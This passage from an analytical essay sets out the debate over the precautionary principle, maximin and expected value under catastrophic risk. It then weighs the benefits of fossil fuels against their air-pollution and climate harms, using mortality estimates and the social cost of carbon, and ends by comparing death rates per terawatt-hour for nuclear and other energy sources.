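Environmental law has a different rule for uncertain dangers, the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions. Under the weaker one, from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people object to this, but it does not specify which measures to take. The stronger version came from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. It requires precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* notes that strong versions also apply to threats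 that are neither serious nor irreversible.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he objects that it "leads in no direction at all", because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. The principle forbids building a new reactor because it might melt down, but also forbids leaving it unbuilt because a coal-fired power station might then run for longer and its smoke might kill people.

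Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they tend to assume that nature is harmless. They worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about those that don't, such as heat waves. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is, or they miss the side effects of regulation.

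Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong principle as a rule about the burden of proof. On this reading, companies must investigate the dangers of their products, and regulators can still approve a product once they have the evidence. This avoids paralysis, but regulators must still decide how much evidence is enough, and the delay harms people who need the product.

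In the later paper *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) supports precautions against the worst cases when a catastrophe is possible, and gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. The first two are reasons to take expected value more seriously, and only the third is a reason to use another rule.

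### When to plan for the worst case

When there are no probabilities, the obvious alternative to expected value is maximin, which selects the option with the best worst outcome, but it is too cautious on its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Under maximin, the first option is better because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if the second would yield 15 in 99 cases out of 100.

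In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using maximin only when four conditions hold, which he adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, and they must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options it rejects must have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats must be realistic. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. He thinks disputes about climate change are mostly over whether the conditions hold.

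Under these conditions, Gardiner's principle gives no reason to decline limited adoption in the invented gamble, whereas plain maximin does. Full adoption could have an unacceptable outcome, but limited adoption could at worst reduce welfare from 100 to 80, which many people would tolerate. The condition about gains is harder to meet. A comfortable society might care little about rising from 100 to 200, but people dying of a disease the technology could cure would care a great deal.

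Sunstein came to accept a limited role for maximin too. In *Laws of Fear*, he calls it especially important for extremely bad outcomes whose probability science cannot estimate. In *Maximin*, he still considers it a poor general rule for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being.

The cautious option is not always clear. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that a dose of iron acetate might save. The chemical would certainly harm animals that drink the water, which counts as a loss of 5, while the lake's death counts as a loss of 12. Scientists disagree about whether the lake will survive only if treated, recover without treatment, or die either way.

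| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the lake | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, people leave the lake alone, because the worst outcome is then −12 rather than −17. Under minimax regret, they treat it, because their greatest possible regret is then 5 rather than 7. Hansson thinks maximin is the truly precautionary rule, while the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to missed benefits. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects any ranking of precautionary principles from weak to strong, citing the variety of safety practices in navigation.

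### Local harm and ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader known for his writing on rare events, would limit precaution to a small class of dangers. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) leave harm that stays local to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They apply the precautionary principle only where harm could spread through the whole system and be irreversible, and where a single event could outweigh all the others (a fat tail). In such cases the people proposing an action must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

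One argument against accepting even a small risk of ruin is that the risk accumulates. If a one in 10,000 chance of ruin seems reasonable to take once, it also seems reasonable to take again, and with enough repetitions ruin becomes almost certain. Another argument is that ruin lasts forever, so the harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it.

Taleb and colleagues would judge small amounts of nuclear power by careful cost-benefit analysis rather than the precautionary principle, because scientists have studied meltdowns extensively and the damage, though it can be great, is much less than global. They would invoke the principle for large amounts, because of risks that nobody has yet seen. They also worry about waste that stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants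 and spread beyond anyone's control.

They do not say how much nuclear power is too much, and it is not obvious why the amount should matter so much. Ten times as many reactors would probably have more accidents, but a meltdown in France does not cause one in Japan. A hidden defect in a design used everywhere could cause many failures at once, though even that would fall well short of human extinction. Their case against modified crops is also open to doubt, because it relies more on the possibility that harm could spread than on a likely route from a modified plant to global ruin.

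The argument from repetition assumes that the risk does not fall quickly enough as people learn, the same assumption that made disaster look inevitable in Bostrom's urn. The argument from infinite harm has a worse problem. If declining a technology also leaves some chance of extinction, for example from a pandemic that the technology could have stopped, then every option has an infinite expected loss and the calculation cannot rank them. The Kelly rule fails in the same way, since every option has an average logarithm of minus infinity. A society could instead minimise the chance of extinction before considering anything else, but then it would have to give up nearly all its comforts if doing so reduced that chance by even one in a trillion.

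Taleb and colleagues partly answer this by treating some risks as practically zero, such as those from natural variations that life has survived for three billion years. That seems sensible, but it requires deciding which probabilities are too small to count.

### The case for keeping expected value

Suppose a shipping company can buy one of two safety devices. The first would certainly save 10 passengers. The second has a 50 per cent chance of saving 30 and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody, so it would save 15 on average. If nobody knows who will be in danger, a company that chose the first device because it was more certain would give every passenger a lower chance of survival.

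Expected value can also account for irreversibility. In the invented gamble, the score of 0 for everyone's death covers only the people alive now. If the loss of future generations subtracts 900, the catastrophe scores −900. With a 70 per cent chance of safety, full adoption then has an expected value of −130, and limited adoption is the best choice. Full adoption becomes best only if the chance of safety is above about 93 per cent. So someone who finds full adoption reckless may disagree with the original scores rather than with expected value.

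Buchak thinks reasonable people can disagree about a choice even when they have the correct values and probabilities. She compares a coin toss that pays ten dollars or nothing with a guaranteed four dollars. A cautious person offered this choice once might take the four dollars. But over a long series almost everyone should prefer the coin tosses, which will almost certainly average about five dollars each. Attitudes to risk therefore matter less when a choice is repeated, and more when it is made only once and the worst case is terrible. This averaging does not make a series of technologies that could cause extinction safer, because one extinction would end the series.

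Her main example is climate policy. In a deliberately simple model, unrestricted emissions give future people a 5 per cent chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and a 95 per cent chance of a benefit worth 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1 per cent but gives up the benefit. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected value, −25 against −100. If a cautious person weights the better outcome by $p^{2.5}$ instead of its probability $p$, the values become about −764 and −248, and limiting emissions is better.

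A person with this attitude still cares about good outcomes, but gives the worse half of the possibilities nearly five times as much weight as the better half. Buchak tentatively suggests that this is close to the limit of reasonable caution, and she considers maximin too cautious. Her rule would also avoid the shipping company's mistake, because it applies the weights to each person's own prospects rather than to the total number of lives.

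### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Expected value has a serious difficulty of its own, which philosophers call fanaticism. A large enough prize outweighs any ordinary good, however small the chance of getting it. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) illustrates this with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger who says he is a wizard promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for someone's wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but if the promise is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. The paper compares this with Bostrom's argument that if there is even a 1 per cent chance that $10^{54}$ people could live in future, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than saving a billion lives.

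It is surprisingly hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something equally strange. Suppose someone is certain to win a good prize and can swap it for a 99.9 per cent chance of a prize ten times as good. She can then keep making such swaps, each time multiplying the prize by ten and her chance of winning by 0.999. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 20,000 of them she has about one chance in 490 million of winning anything.

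The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a sequence like this to set out three options. We can accept the final gamble, which is reckless. We can refuse one of the swaps, which means that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability. Or we can say that each swap is an improvement but the last gamble is not better than the first prize, which means that "better than" is not transitive. Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism because he finds the alternatives worse. Some imply, for example, that the right choice today can depend on how well life went in distant places or ancient times, which nobody can now affect.

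Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring risks that fall below some threshold of probability or plausibility. A threshold would deal with the wizard, but people could get around it by dividing a risk into small parts. If regulators ignored any risk below one in 100,000, they could approve a thousand experiments that each had a one in a million chance of ending the world. Together, these would carry a risk of about one in 1,000.

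Fanaticism is less of a problem for technologies whose probability of catastrophe is not tiny. People who think AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction can justify their concern without assuming $10^{54}$ future lives. Cremer and Kemp reply that this argument relies on doubtful probability estimates and leaves open what to do about more speculative dangers.

### Who agreed to the gamble?

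Cremer and Kemp accept expected value as a useful theoretical tool but object to how researchers use it to study existential risk. The probabilities are mostly guesses, and the value of the future depends on moral views many people do not share, such as the view that adding more happy people makes the world better. A single figure can make these guesses and moral views look like scientific findings. Ord has written that humanity will have time to think once it reaches safety, and Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are in such plans. They say that a small, unrepresentative group, backed by very rich donors, has too much influence over which risks seem worth taking. They want more public deliberation and more attention to delaying or stopping dangerous technologies.

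The same complaint applies to anyone who develops a technology that could kill people who never agreed to the risk. Total expected value doesn't show how unevenly a gamble's gains and risks are distributed. Suppose the society in the invented gamble has 100 members, each with a welfare of 1. If full adoption succeeds, the developer gains 90 and the other 99 members share a gain of 10. With a 90 per cent chance of success, the total expected value is 180, compared with 100 now, but each of the other 99 has an expected welfare of about 0.99, slightly less than before.

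One reply is that the developer could share the gains more equally. This would improve everyone's expected outcome but would not give them a choice about the risk. Another reply is that requiring everyone's consent would rule out almost every option, including doing nothing, since people who die while waiting for a new medicine did not consent to the delay. Drivers and airlines also impose small risks on strangers without asking, and most people accept this because they benefit from similar freedoms and can vote to change the rules.

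Buchak argues that when we do not know how someone feels about risk, we should assume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. If the back seat belts in her car were broken, for example, she would need her passengers' permission to drive them, but not to repair the belts first and arrive late. She does not demand unanimity, because giving every such cautious person a veto might be too cautious, since it would ignore everyone who would prefer to take the risk. But on climate change, she thinks future people's preferences should count for at least as much as ours, because there are at least as many of them and they have more to lose.

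Democratic decisions would give people alive today more say, but a majority can choose a reckless gamble, and future people cannot vote. If the gamble ends in extinction, they will never exist, so on a strict person-affecting view they have no complaint. The objection from consent would then have to rest on the people alive when the decision is made.

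## Have fossil fuels done more good than harm?

Fossil fuels have probably done more good than harm so far, although the warming they have caused will last for centuries. Whether using more of them does more good than harm depends on the fuel and its use. In most places, burning more coal for electricity now does more harm than good, but switching a family from wood to bottled gas for cooking may still save lives.

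### Did industry need coal?

The historian E. A. Wrigley argued in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010) that before coal, land limited how much a country could produce. Workers ate crops, horses ate hay and furnaces burned wood, so making more iron left less land for food. Coal removed this limit because it holds energy that plants captured hundreds of millions of years ago. Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal England and Wales burned in 1800 with wood would have taken woodland covering about a third of their land area, rising to one and a half times their land area by 1850.

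Other economic historians give coal a smaller role. Nick von Tunzelmann calculated in 1978 that without James Watt's improved steam engine, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower, since many factories ran on water power. In 2007 Gregory Clark and David Jacks studied what mine operators paid landowners for the right to dig. They concluded that England's coal reserves added almost nothing to English incomes during the Industrial Revolution.

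Neither result is strong evidence about a world with no coal at all. Steam engines made their largest contribution to British growth after 1850, long after von Tunzelmann's date. A landowner also cannot charge much for coal if his neighbours have plenty, however much people need it.

Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke compared European cities at different distances from coalfields, before and after coal-powered technology became available. Because prosperous cities might have searched harder for coal, Fernihough and O'Rourke also used the distance to rocks from the Carboniferous period, which often contain coal and whose location no city could influence. From 1800 onwards, cities near coal grew much faster than those farther away. They estimate that coal explains at least 60 per cent of the growth in European city populations between 1750 and 1900. Coal presumably drew some people and factories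 from elsewhere in Europe, so its effect on Europe as a whole was probably smaller.

Without fossil fuels, growth would probably have been slower, especially after 1850. Rivers could have driven more mills and, later, more generators, but a country probably could not have made steel on a large scale with charcoal. Nobody knows whether the delay would have been decades or centuries.

Fossil fuels also feed people. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia, the basis of nitrogen fertiliser, from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air:

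$$\mathrm{N_2 + 3H_2 \rightarrow 2NH_3}$$

Nearly all the hydrogen used to make synthetic nitrogen fertiliser comes from natural gas or coal. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this fertiliser fed about 48 per cent of the world's population. Fossil fuels do not deserve all the credit, because factories can also get hydrogen by splitting water with electricity. A Norwegian company did this with hydropower from the late 1920s, but the method generally cost more than using fossil fuels.

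Transport and electricity still rely heavily on fossil fuels. According to *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024), part of a yearly review by an international group of researchers, fossil fuels supplied 95 per cent of the energy used in road transport in 2021. Coal and gas generate more than half of the world's electricity.

For some of the poorest people, a fossil fuel would be an improvement on what they burn now. The same report attributes about 2.3 million deaths in 2020 to indoor smoke from solid household fuels in 65 countries. In the least developed countries, polluting biomass such as wood still supplies 88 per cent of household energy, according to Gândul's *Raportul Lancet Countdown 2026. Schimbările climatice accelerează criza globală de sănătate* (2026). A family that switches from wood to bottled gas breathes much less smoke. An electric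 stove would be cleaner still, but the family would need to be able to afford it and have reliable power.

### Epstein's moral case

The American writer Alex Epstein defends fossil fuels in *The Moral Case for Fossil Fuels* (2014) and *Fossil Future* (2022). He judges energy by whether it helps people live long and fulfilling lives, and objects to treating human impact on nature as bad in itself. He argues that cheap and reliable energy lets machines do work that people would otherwise do by hand or not at all. He therefore compares experts who discuss only the side effects of fossil fuels to doctors who discuss only the side effects of a medicine.

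Epstein applies this to the climate too. He thinks nature is dangerous and that people make it safer with heating, irrigation, strong buildings and storm warnings, all of which take energy. He calls this "climate mastery" and points out that the death rate from climate-related disasters has fallen by about 98 per cent over the past century. He accepts that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but expects people with plenty of energy to adapt.

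Epstein is right that a list of harms cannot settle the matter. His disaster figure is less persuasive than it looks, because a few huge floods and droughts, mainly in China and the Soviet Union, account for many of the deaths in the 1920s and 1930s. War and bad government made some of the resulting famines worse. Better forecasts and food aid also prevent deaths today, and fossil fuels funded only part of this work.

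A more serious problem is that most of the benefits Epstein describes come from energy, whatever its source. He replies that solar and wind power are unreliable and that poor countries cannot grow quickly on them. This argument was stronger in 2014, before solar panels and batteries became much cheaper. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two thirds of the growth in world energy demand. Fossil fuels still supply about 80 per cent of the total, so Epstein has a strong case against giving them up overnight, but a weaker one for building another coal-fired power station where something cleaner would do.

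### How many people does the smoke kill?

Burning fuel produces PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre wide that get deep into the lungs and cause heart disease, strokes and lung cancer. Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon estimated in 2018 that industrial coal smoke explains about a third of the extra mortality in Victorian England's towns compared with the countryside. Estimates of deaths from fossil fuel particles today range from about 1 million to almost 9 million a year.

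No death certificate lists coal smoke as the cause, so researchers have to calculate the number. They estimate how many particles people breathe, use a risk curve to work out how many deaths those particles cause, and decide what share comes from fossil fuels. Suppose $M$ people die in a city each year, and $R(c)$ is the death rate at particle level $c$ divided by the rate in clean air. Cutting the level from $c$ to $c'$ then prevents

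$$M\left(1-\frac{R(c')}{R(c)}\right)$$

deaths a year. Take a city with 100,000 deaths a year, where particles raise the death rate by 40 per cent and half of them come from fossil fuels. If risk rises in a straight line, the other half of the particles would raise the death rate by 20 per cent, so removing the fossil half prevents about 14,300 deaths. But if the curve flattens, so that the remaining half still raises the death rate by 30 per cent, it prevents only about 7,100.

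The shape of the curve relating air pollution to deaths is uncertain because most early studies followed people in fairly clean places, not in cities like Delhi. *Mathematical modeling in the health risk assessment of air pollution-related disease burden* explains that an older curve made up for the missing data with studies of household smoke, second-hand smoke and smokers themselves. This assumes that a gram of particles from cigarette smoke is as harmful as a gram of particles from city air. A later curve, the Global Exposure Mortality Model, uses 41 studies of outdoor air in 16 countries. It gives higher worldwide death totals than the Global Burden of Disease project, according to *Spatiotemporally Detailed Quantification of Air Quality Benefits of Emissions Reductions*.

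Estimates of deaths also depend on which diseases researchers include. Some count only deaths from a few diseases with a well-established link to particles. Erin McDuffie and colleagues did this in *Source sector and fuel contributions to ambient PM2.5 and attributable mortality* (2021) and found that ending the use of fossil fuels would have prevented about 1.05 million deaths in 2017. Others count deaths from all causes, which includes illnesses that the shorter list misses but makes it harder to be sure that the particles are responsible.

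*Air pollution deaths attributable to fossil fuels* (Lelieveld, Haines and colleagues, 2023) took this second approach with a new risk curve and estimated 5.13 million deaths a year from fossil fuels, with a range of 3.63 to 6.32 million. About a fifth of all air pollution deaths in the study had no specified cause, though high blood pressure and diseases such as dementia may account for some of them.

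A comparison with two Lancet Countdown reports shows that risk curves explain only part of the disagreement. *The 2023 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2023) uses older curves than the 2024 report.

| Estimate | Deaths a year from all air pollution that people cause | Deaths a year from fossil fuels | Fossil share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet Countdown 2023, for 2020 | 3.3 million | 1.2 million | 36% |
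| Lancet Countdown 2024, for 2021 | 6.4 million | 2.09 million | 33% |
| Lelieveld and colleagues | About 6.3 million | 5.13 million | 82% |

Pollution levels hardly changed between the first two rows, but the new curves almost doubled the estimated deaths. The last two rows have nearly the same total, so the difference between 2.09 and 5.13 million comes mainly from how much of the pollution the researchers attribute to fossil fuels. Some of this difference may arise because ammonia from farms reacts in the air with gases from power stations and engines to form particles. Many of those particles would not exist without fossil fuels, but a researcher could reasonably attribute part of them to farming.

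The highest well-known estimate comes from Karn Vohra and colleagues, who in 2021 attributed 8.7 million deaths in 2018 to fossil fuels. They ran a model of the atmosphere with and without fossil-fuel emissions, and used a curve relating pollution to deaths from all causes that rises more steeply than older curves. Their estimate for 2012 was 10.2 million, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from minus 47 million to 17 million. The interval is so wide that it includes tens of millions of deaths prevented by pollution, which is a reason to treat the central figure with caution.

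The Lancet Countdown's estimate of deaths from outdoor air pollution caused by fossil fuels has kept rising. Its 2025 report gives 2.52 million deaths in 2022, according to Health Policy Watch's *climate change is here and its killing millions*. The 2026 report gives 2.73 million a year, according to The Straits Times' *Climate change must be declared ‘global health emergency’*. A range of about 2.5 to 5 million deaths a year seems reasonable.

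Researchers usually assume that all particles are equally harmful, so all these totals could be wrong if some are more toxic than others. *Health effects of carbonaceous PM2.5 compounds from residential fuel combustion* attributes 49,000 deaths a year in Europe to carbon-rich particles on that assumption, but 98,000 if those particles are twice as toxic as the rest. Lucas Henneman and colleagues, in *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (2023), found a higher risk from coal particles than earlier studies had found for fine particles in general, so standard methods may undercount deaths from coal.

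### The cost of one more tonne

The Global Carbon Project expects fossil fuels and cement to release 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, 0.4 per cent less than in 2025. These emissions may not fall at all, since Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5 per cent fall to a 0.6 per cent rise. The expected fall may also be temporary, because it is due in large part to a 1.9 per cent drop in emissions from oil during the conflict with Iran. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the expected total to 43.3 billion tonnes, slightly more than in 2025.

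The World Meteorological Organization put the average temperature in 2024 at about 1.55 degrees above the late 1800s. Part of that was natural variation, and long-term human-caused warming was nearer 1.4 degrees. To limit long-term warming to 1.5 degrees, the world can emit only about another 150 billion tonnes of CO2, according to dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). That is less than four years of emissions at the current rate. Hindustan Times' *How climate crisis is hurting India more than the world* reports projected warming of 2.6 to 3.4 degrees by the end of the century.

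The Lancet Countdown attributes 710,000 deaths in 2023 to heat, and about 71.5 per cent of those, or roughly 510,000, to climate change. This figure does not subtract the deaths from cold that milder winters prevent.

Economists summarise the future damage as the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of all the harm from releasing one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They run a model of the climate and economy, run it again with an extra tonne, and compare the two. If the extra tonne does damage worth $D_t$ in year $t$, and the discount rate is $r$, then

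$$\text{SCC} = \sum_{t} \frac{D_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that the result depends heavily on $r$. Many economists calculate the rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey,

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

Here $\delta$ is how much less we value well-being merely because it comes later, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person, and $\eta$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. In a 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern set $\delta$ at 0.1 per cent because he thought it unfair to count people for less just for being born later. With $\eta$ at 1 and growth of 1.3 per cent, his discount rate was 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus preferred a rate of about 5.5 per cent, closer to what people earned on investments. Damage of 100 dollars in a hundred years is worth about 25 dollars today at Stern's rate and 47 cents at Nordhaus's.

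In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at 120 dollars with a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, 190 dollars at 2 per cent and 340 dollars at 1.5 per cent. Officials in the first Trump administration had used figures as low as 1 dollar, by applying a 7 per cent rate and counting only damage inside the United States. In 2025 the second Trump administration told agencies to stop using the social cost of carbon unless a law required it. Economists also disagree about the damage itself. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated in 2024 that a tonne does more than 1,000 dollars of damage, because they found that output falls much more when the whole world is hot than when a single country is.

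At 190 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, the emissions of 2026 will do about 7.3 trillion dollars of damage. The world could still be worse off without any fossil fuels, because people gain much more from some uses than from others. A hospital would pay almost anything to keep its generator running, but the buyer of the last tonne of coal values it at roughly its price, or he would have bought more. Power-station coal sold for around 100 dollars a tonne in 2025. Burning a tonne of it releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which does about 460 dollars of damage, or about 120 dollars if each tonne of carbon dioxide does 51 dollars of damage, the figure the Biden administration used at first. At either figure, the climate damage alone exceeds the benefit of the least valuable uses of coal.

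### Studies that weigh both sides

Karen Clay, Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini studied American coal-fired power stations from 1938 to 1962, when almost no rules limited their smoke. They compared infant deaths and house prices in nearby counties as new plants opened and burned more coal. They estimate that by 1962 the smoke was killing about 3,500 infants a year, more than one in every thousand born.

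But the effect of burning more coal in local power stations depended on how many homes already had electricity. Where few did, it reduced infant mortality and raised house prices, because electricity let families replace smoky stoves, keep food cold and pump clean water. In counties where nearly everyone already had electricity, more coal meant more infant deaths and lower house prices. A district's first power station could therefore do more good than harm even when later ones did not. The same may be true in parts of Africa today, but governments there can choose solar panels, which American counties could not do in 1940.

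In 2011 Nicholas Muller, Robert Mendelsohn and William Nordhaus compared the air pollution damage from each American industry with its value added, which is its sales minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. They used data for 2002 and counted each early death at the value of a statistical life. For coal-fired power stations, their main estimate of the damage, which left out climate change, was 2.2 times the value added, with a range of 0.8 to 5.6 depending on their assumptions. Subtracting the main estimate from the national accounts would have made coal power appear to shrink the American economy.

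Muller and his colleagues' result shows that coal plants were polluting far too much, but they did not conclude that the government should close every plant. Value added leaves out what customers gain from electricity beyond the price they pay, and in 2002 the United States could not have quickly replaced the half of its electricity that came from coal. Fitting filters and burning cleaner coal would often have been cheaper than closing plants.

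American power companies later did much of this and closed many plants. Henneman and colleagues attribute to particles from coal power about 460,000 deaths between 1999 and 2020 among Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. These deaths averaged more than 43,000 a year up to 2007 but fell to 1,600 in 2020, so the average for the whole period would greatly overstate the particle deaths from a plant running in 2020. The remaining plants still emitted carbon dioxide, because filters for soot and sulphur do not catch it.

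Peter Tschofen, Inês Azevedo and Muller found in 2019 that damage from fine particles across the American economy fell by about 20 per cent between 2008 and 2014, largely because electricity became cleaner. Simon Black and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund estimated that fossil fuel prices worldwide in 2022 fell about 7 trillion dollars short of the fuels' full costs, a gap equal to 7 per cent of world output. Direct subsidies made up 1.3 trillion dollars of this, and most of the rest was air pollution and climate damage that buyers did not pay for.

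None of these studies settles whether fossil fuels have done more good than harm overall, which would require a comparison with a world that never had them. Life expectancy allows a rough check. Lelieveld and others estimated in 2020 that air pollution from fossil fuels shortens the average life by about 1.1 years. Even with that loss, life expectancy has risen by about 43 years since 1800. On this measure, fossil fuels have so far done more good than harm if they account for more than about one fortieth of the gain. Vaccines and clean water explain much of it, but it would be surprising if fertiliser, steel, transport and electricity explained less than a fortieth.

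This calculation leaves out future warming and the effects on animals, including those in factory farms, whose feed is grown partly with cheap fertiliser. It also assumes that the right baseline is a world that developed more slowly. As with farming, the billions of extra people whom industry and fertiliser helped support are a large benefit on an impersonal view, while a strict person-affecting view faces the non-identity problem.

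If fossil fuels get credit for industrial growth, they also get some of the blame for the harms that growth made possible. Without fossil fuels, the world might have gone a long time without polio vaccines, but perhaps also without nuclear weapons.

### How bad could the warming get?

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth eventually warms if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gave a best estimate of 3 degrees, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 and a very likely range of 2 to 5. If $S$ is the sensitivity and the concentration rises from $C_0$ to $C$, the eventual warming is roughly

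$$\Delta T = S\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)$$

Before industrialisation, the atmosphere contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide. If the concentration reached 700, including other greenhouse gases as their carbon dioxide equivalent, the world would eventually warm by about 4 degrees if climate sensitivity is 3 degrees per doubling, and by 6.6 degrees if it is 5. In 2015 Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman put the chance of more than 6 degrees on such a path at about 10 per cent, which would require a sensitivity above 4.5. The IPCC's later range still leaves a somewhat less than one in ten chance that sensitivity is that high, so the risk of extreme warming at a given concentration has not fallen much. The larger change is that 700 parts per million now looks less likely, because clean energy has become much cheaper.

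The formula also leaves out some slow feedbacks, such as carbon escaping from thawing permafrost, and countries could abandon their climate policies. Warming of 6 degrees would make outdoor work deadly in much of the tropics for part of the year and would probably cut harvests severely. But it would not make the whole planet uninhabitable.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in 1,000. John Halstead, who reviewed the question at length in 2022, thought the risk was closer to one in 100,000 and struggled to get an estimate above one in 1,000. He could find no plausible way for heat alone to kill everyone. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues objected that scientists had studied warming above 3 degrees too little for anyone to be reassured. They worried less about heat alone than about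 famine, disease and war compounding one another. Their objection is a good reason for research but gives little guidance on the probability.

On Ord's estimate, the expected loss is 8 million of the people alive now, fewer than fossil-fuel smoke kills in three years on the Lancet Countdown's latest figure. Someone who mainly cares about people alive now should therefore worry more about smoke and ordinary climate damage than about extinction. If a trillion future lives count as well, the expected loss grows to about 1 billion on Ord's estimate and 10 million on Halstead's, so it matters whose estimate is closer to the truth. Even a loss of 1 billion might not outweigh the billions of extra lives that fossil fuels have helped to support, but with $10^{16}$ future lives at stake, the expected loss would outweigh them on either estimate.

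### Coal for a second industrial revolution

Burning coal could also make it harder to recover if civilisation collapsed for some other reason, such as a nuclear war or pandemic. Survivors might need coal to rebuild industry, and miners have already taken much of the coal that people could reach with simple tools. In 1964 the astronomer Fred Hoyle argued that without coal, oil and rich metal ores, no species could climb back to advanced technology.

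The loss could be large even if the chance of collapse is small. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a collapse, and that using up the accessible coal lowers the chance of recovery from 95 to 90 per cent. Using up the coal would then add one in 2,000 to the risk of existential catastrophe, which is half of Ord's figure for climate change. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good evidence for either the chance of collapse or the effect on recovery.

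Lewis Dartnell, a scientist who has written about rebuilding civilisation after a collapse, thinks survivors could use charcoal, wood gas and hydropower, but that progress would be slow and might stop well short of modern industry. They would have some advantages over eighteenth-century England, including books, scrap metal and the knowledge that electric motors work. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks people would probably recover, but still counts the loss of easily reached coal as a reason to stop burning it.

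How much this argument matters depends on the dispute between Wrigley and his critics. If industry could not have grown without coal, fossil fuels deserve more credit for the past two centuries, but using up the shallow deposits is also more dangerous. If water power and ingenuity would have been enough, fossil fuels deserve less credit and the coal is less valuable as insurance. Large shallow deposits remain, particularly in the United States and Australia, so governments could preserve some of this insurance by leaving a few unmined, even if the world keeps burning coal from elsewhere.

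## Does nuclear power save more lives than it costs?

Civilian nuclear power has almost certainly prevented far more deaths than it has caused, because power companies would otherwise have burned more coal. Building new reactors is less clearly the best way to save lives now, since solar and wind power are about as safe and usually cheaper. This comparison covers only reactors that generate electricity and excludes any effect they may have on the spread of nuclear weapons.

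### Deaths per terawatt-hour

A fair comparison divides the deaths from each energy source by the electricity it produces. The usual unit is the terawatt-hour (TWh), or a billion kilowatt-hours, which is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. *Electricity generation and health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) compared the health burden of each fuel from extraction to waste. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* uses its figures for fossil fuels and newer ones for the other sources.

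| Source | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| Brown coal | 32.7 |
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The rates include deaths from air pollution and from accidents in mines, transport and power stations. They leave out deaths from climate change and illnesses that people survive. The order of the last three is uncertain because their ranges of uncertainty overlap and the list of wind and solar accidents ends in 2013.

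The coal figure is probably too low for the world as a whole, because it describes European power stations, which have good filters, and because newer research attributes more deaths to smoke than Markandya and Wilkinson did. Our World in Data calculates that the worldwide rate could be between 93 and 224 deaths per TWh. Nobody has published a better set of rates, so Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) still uses the 2007 figures for fossil fuels.

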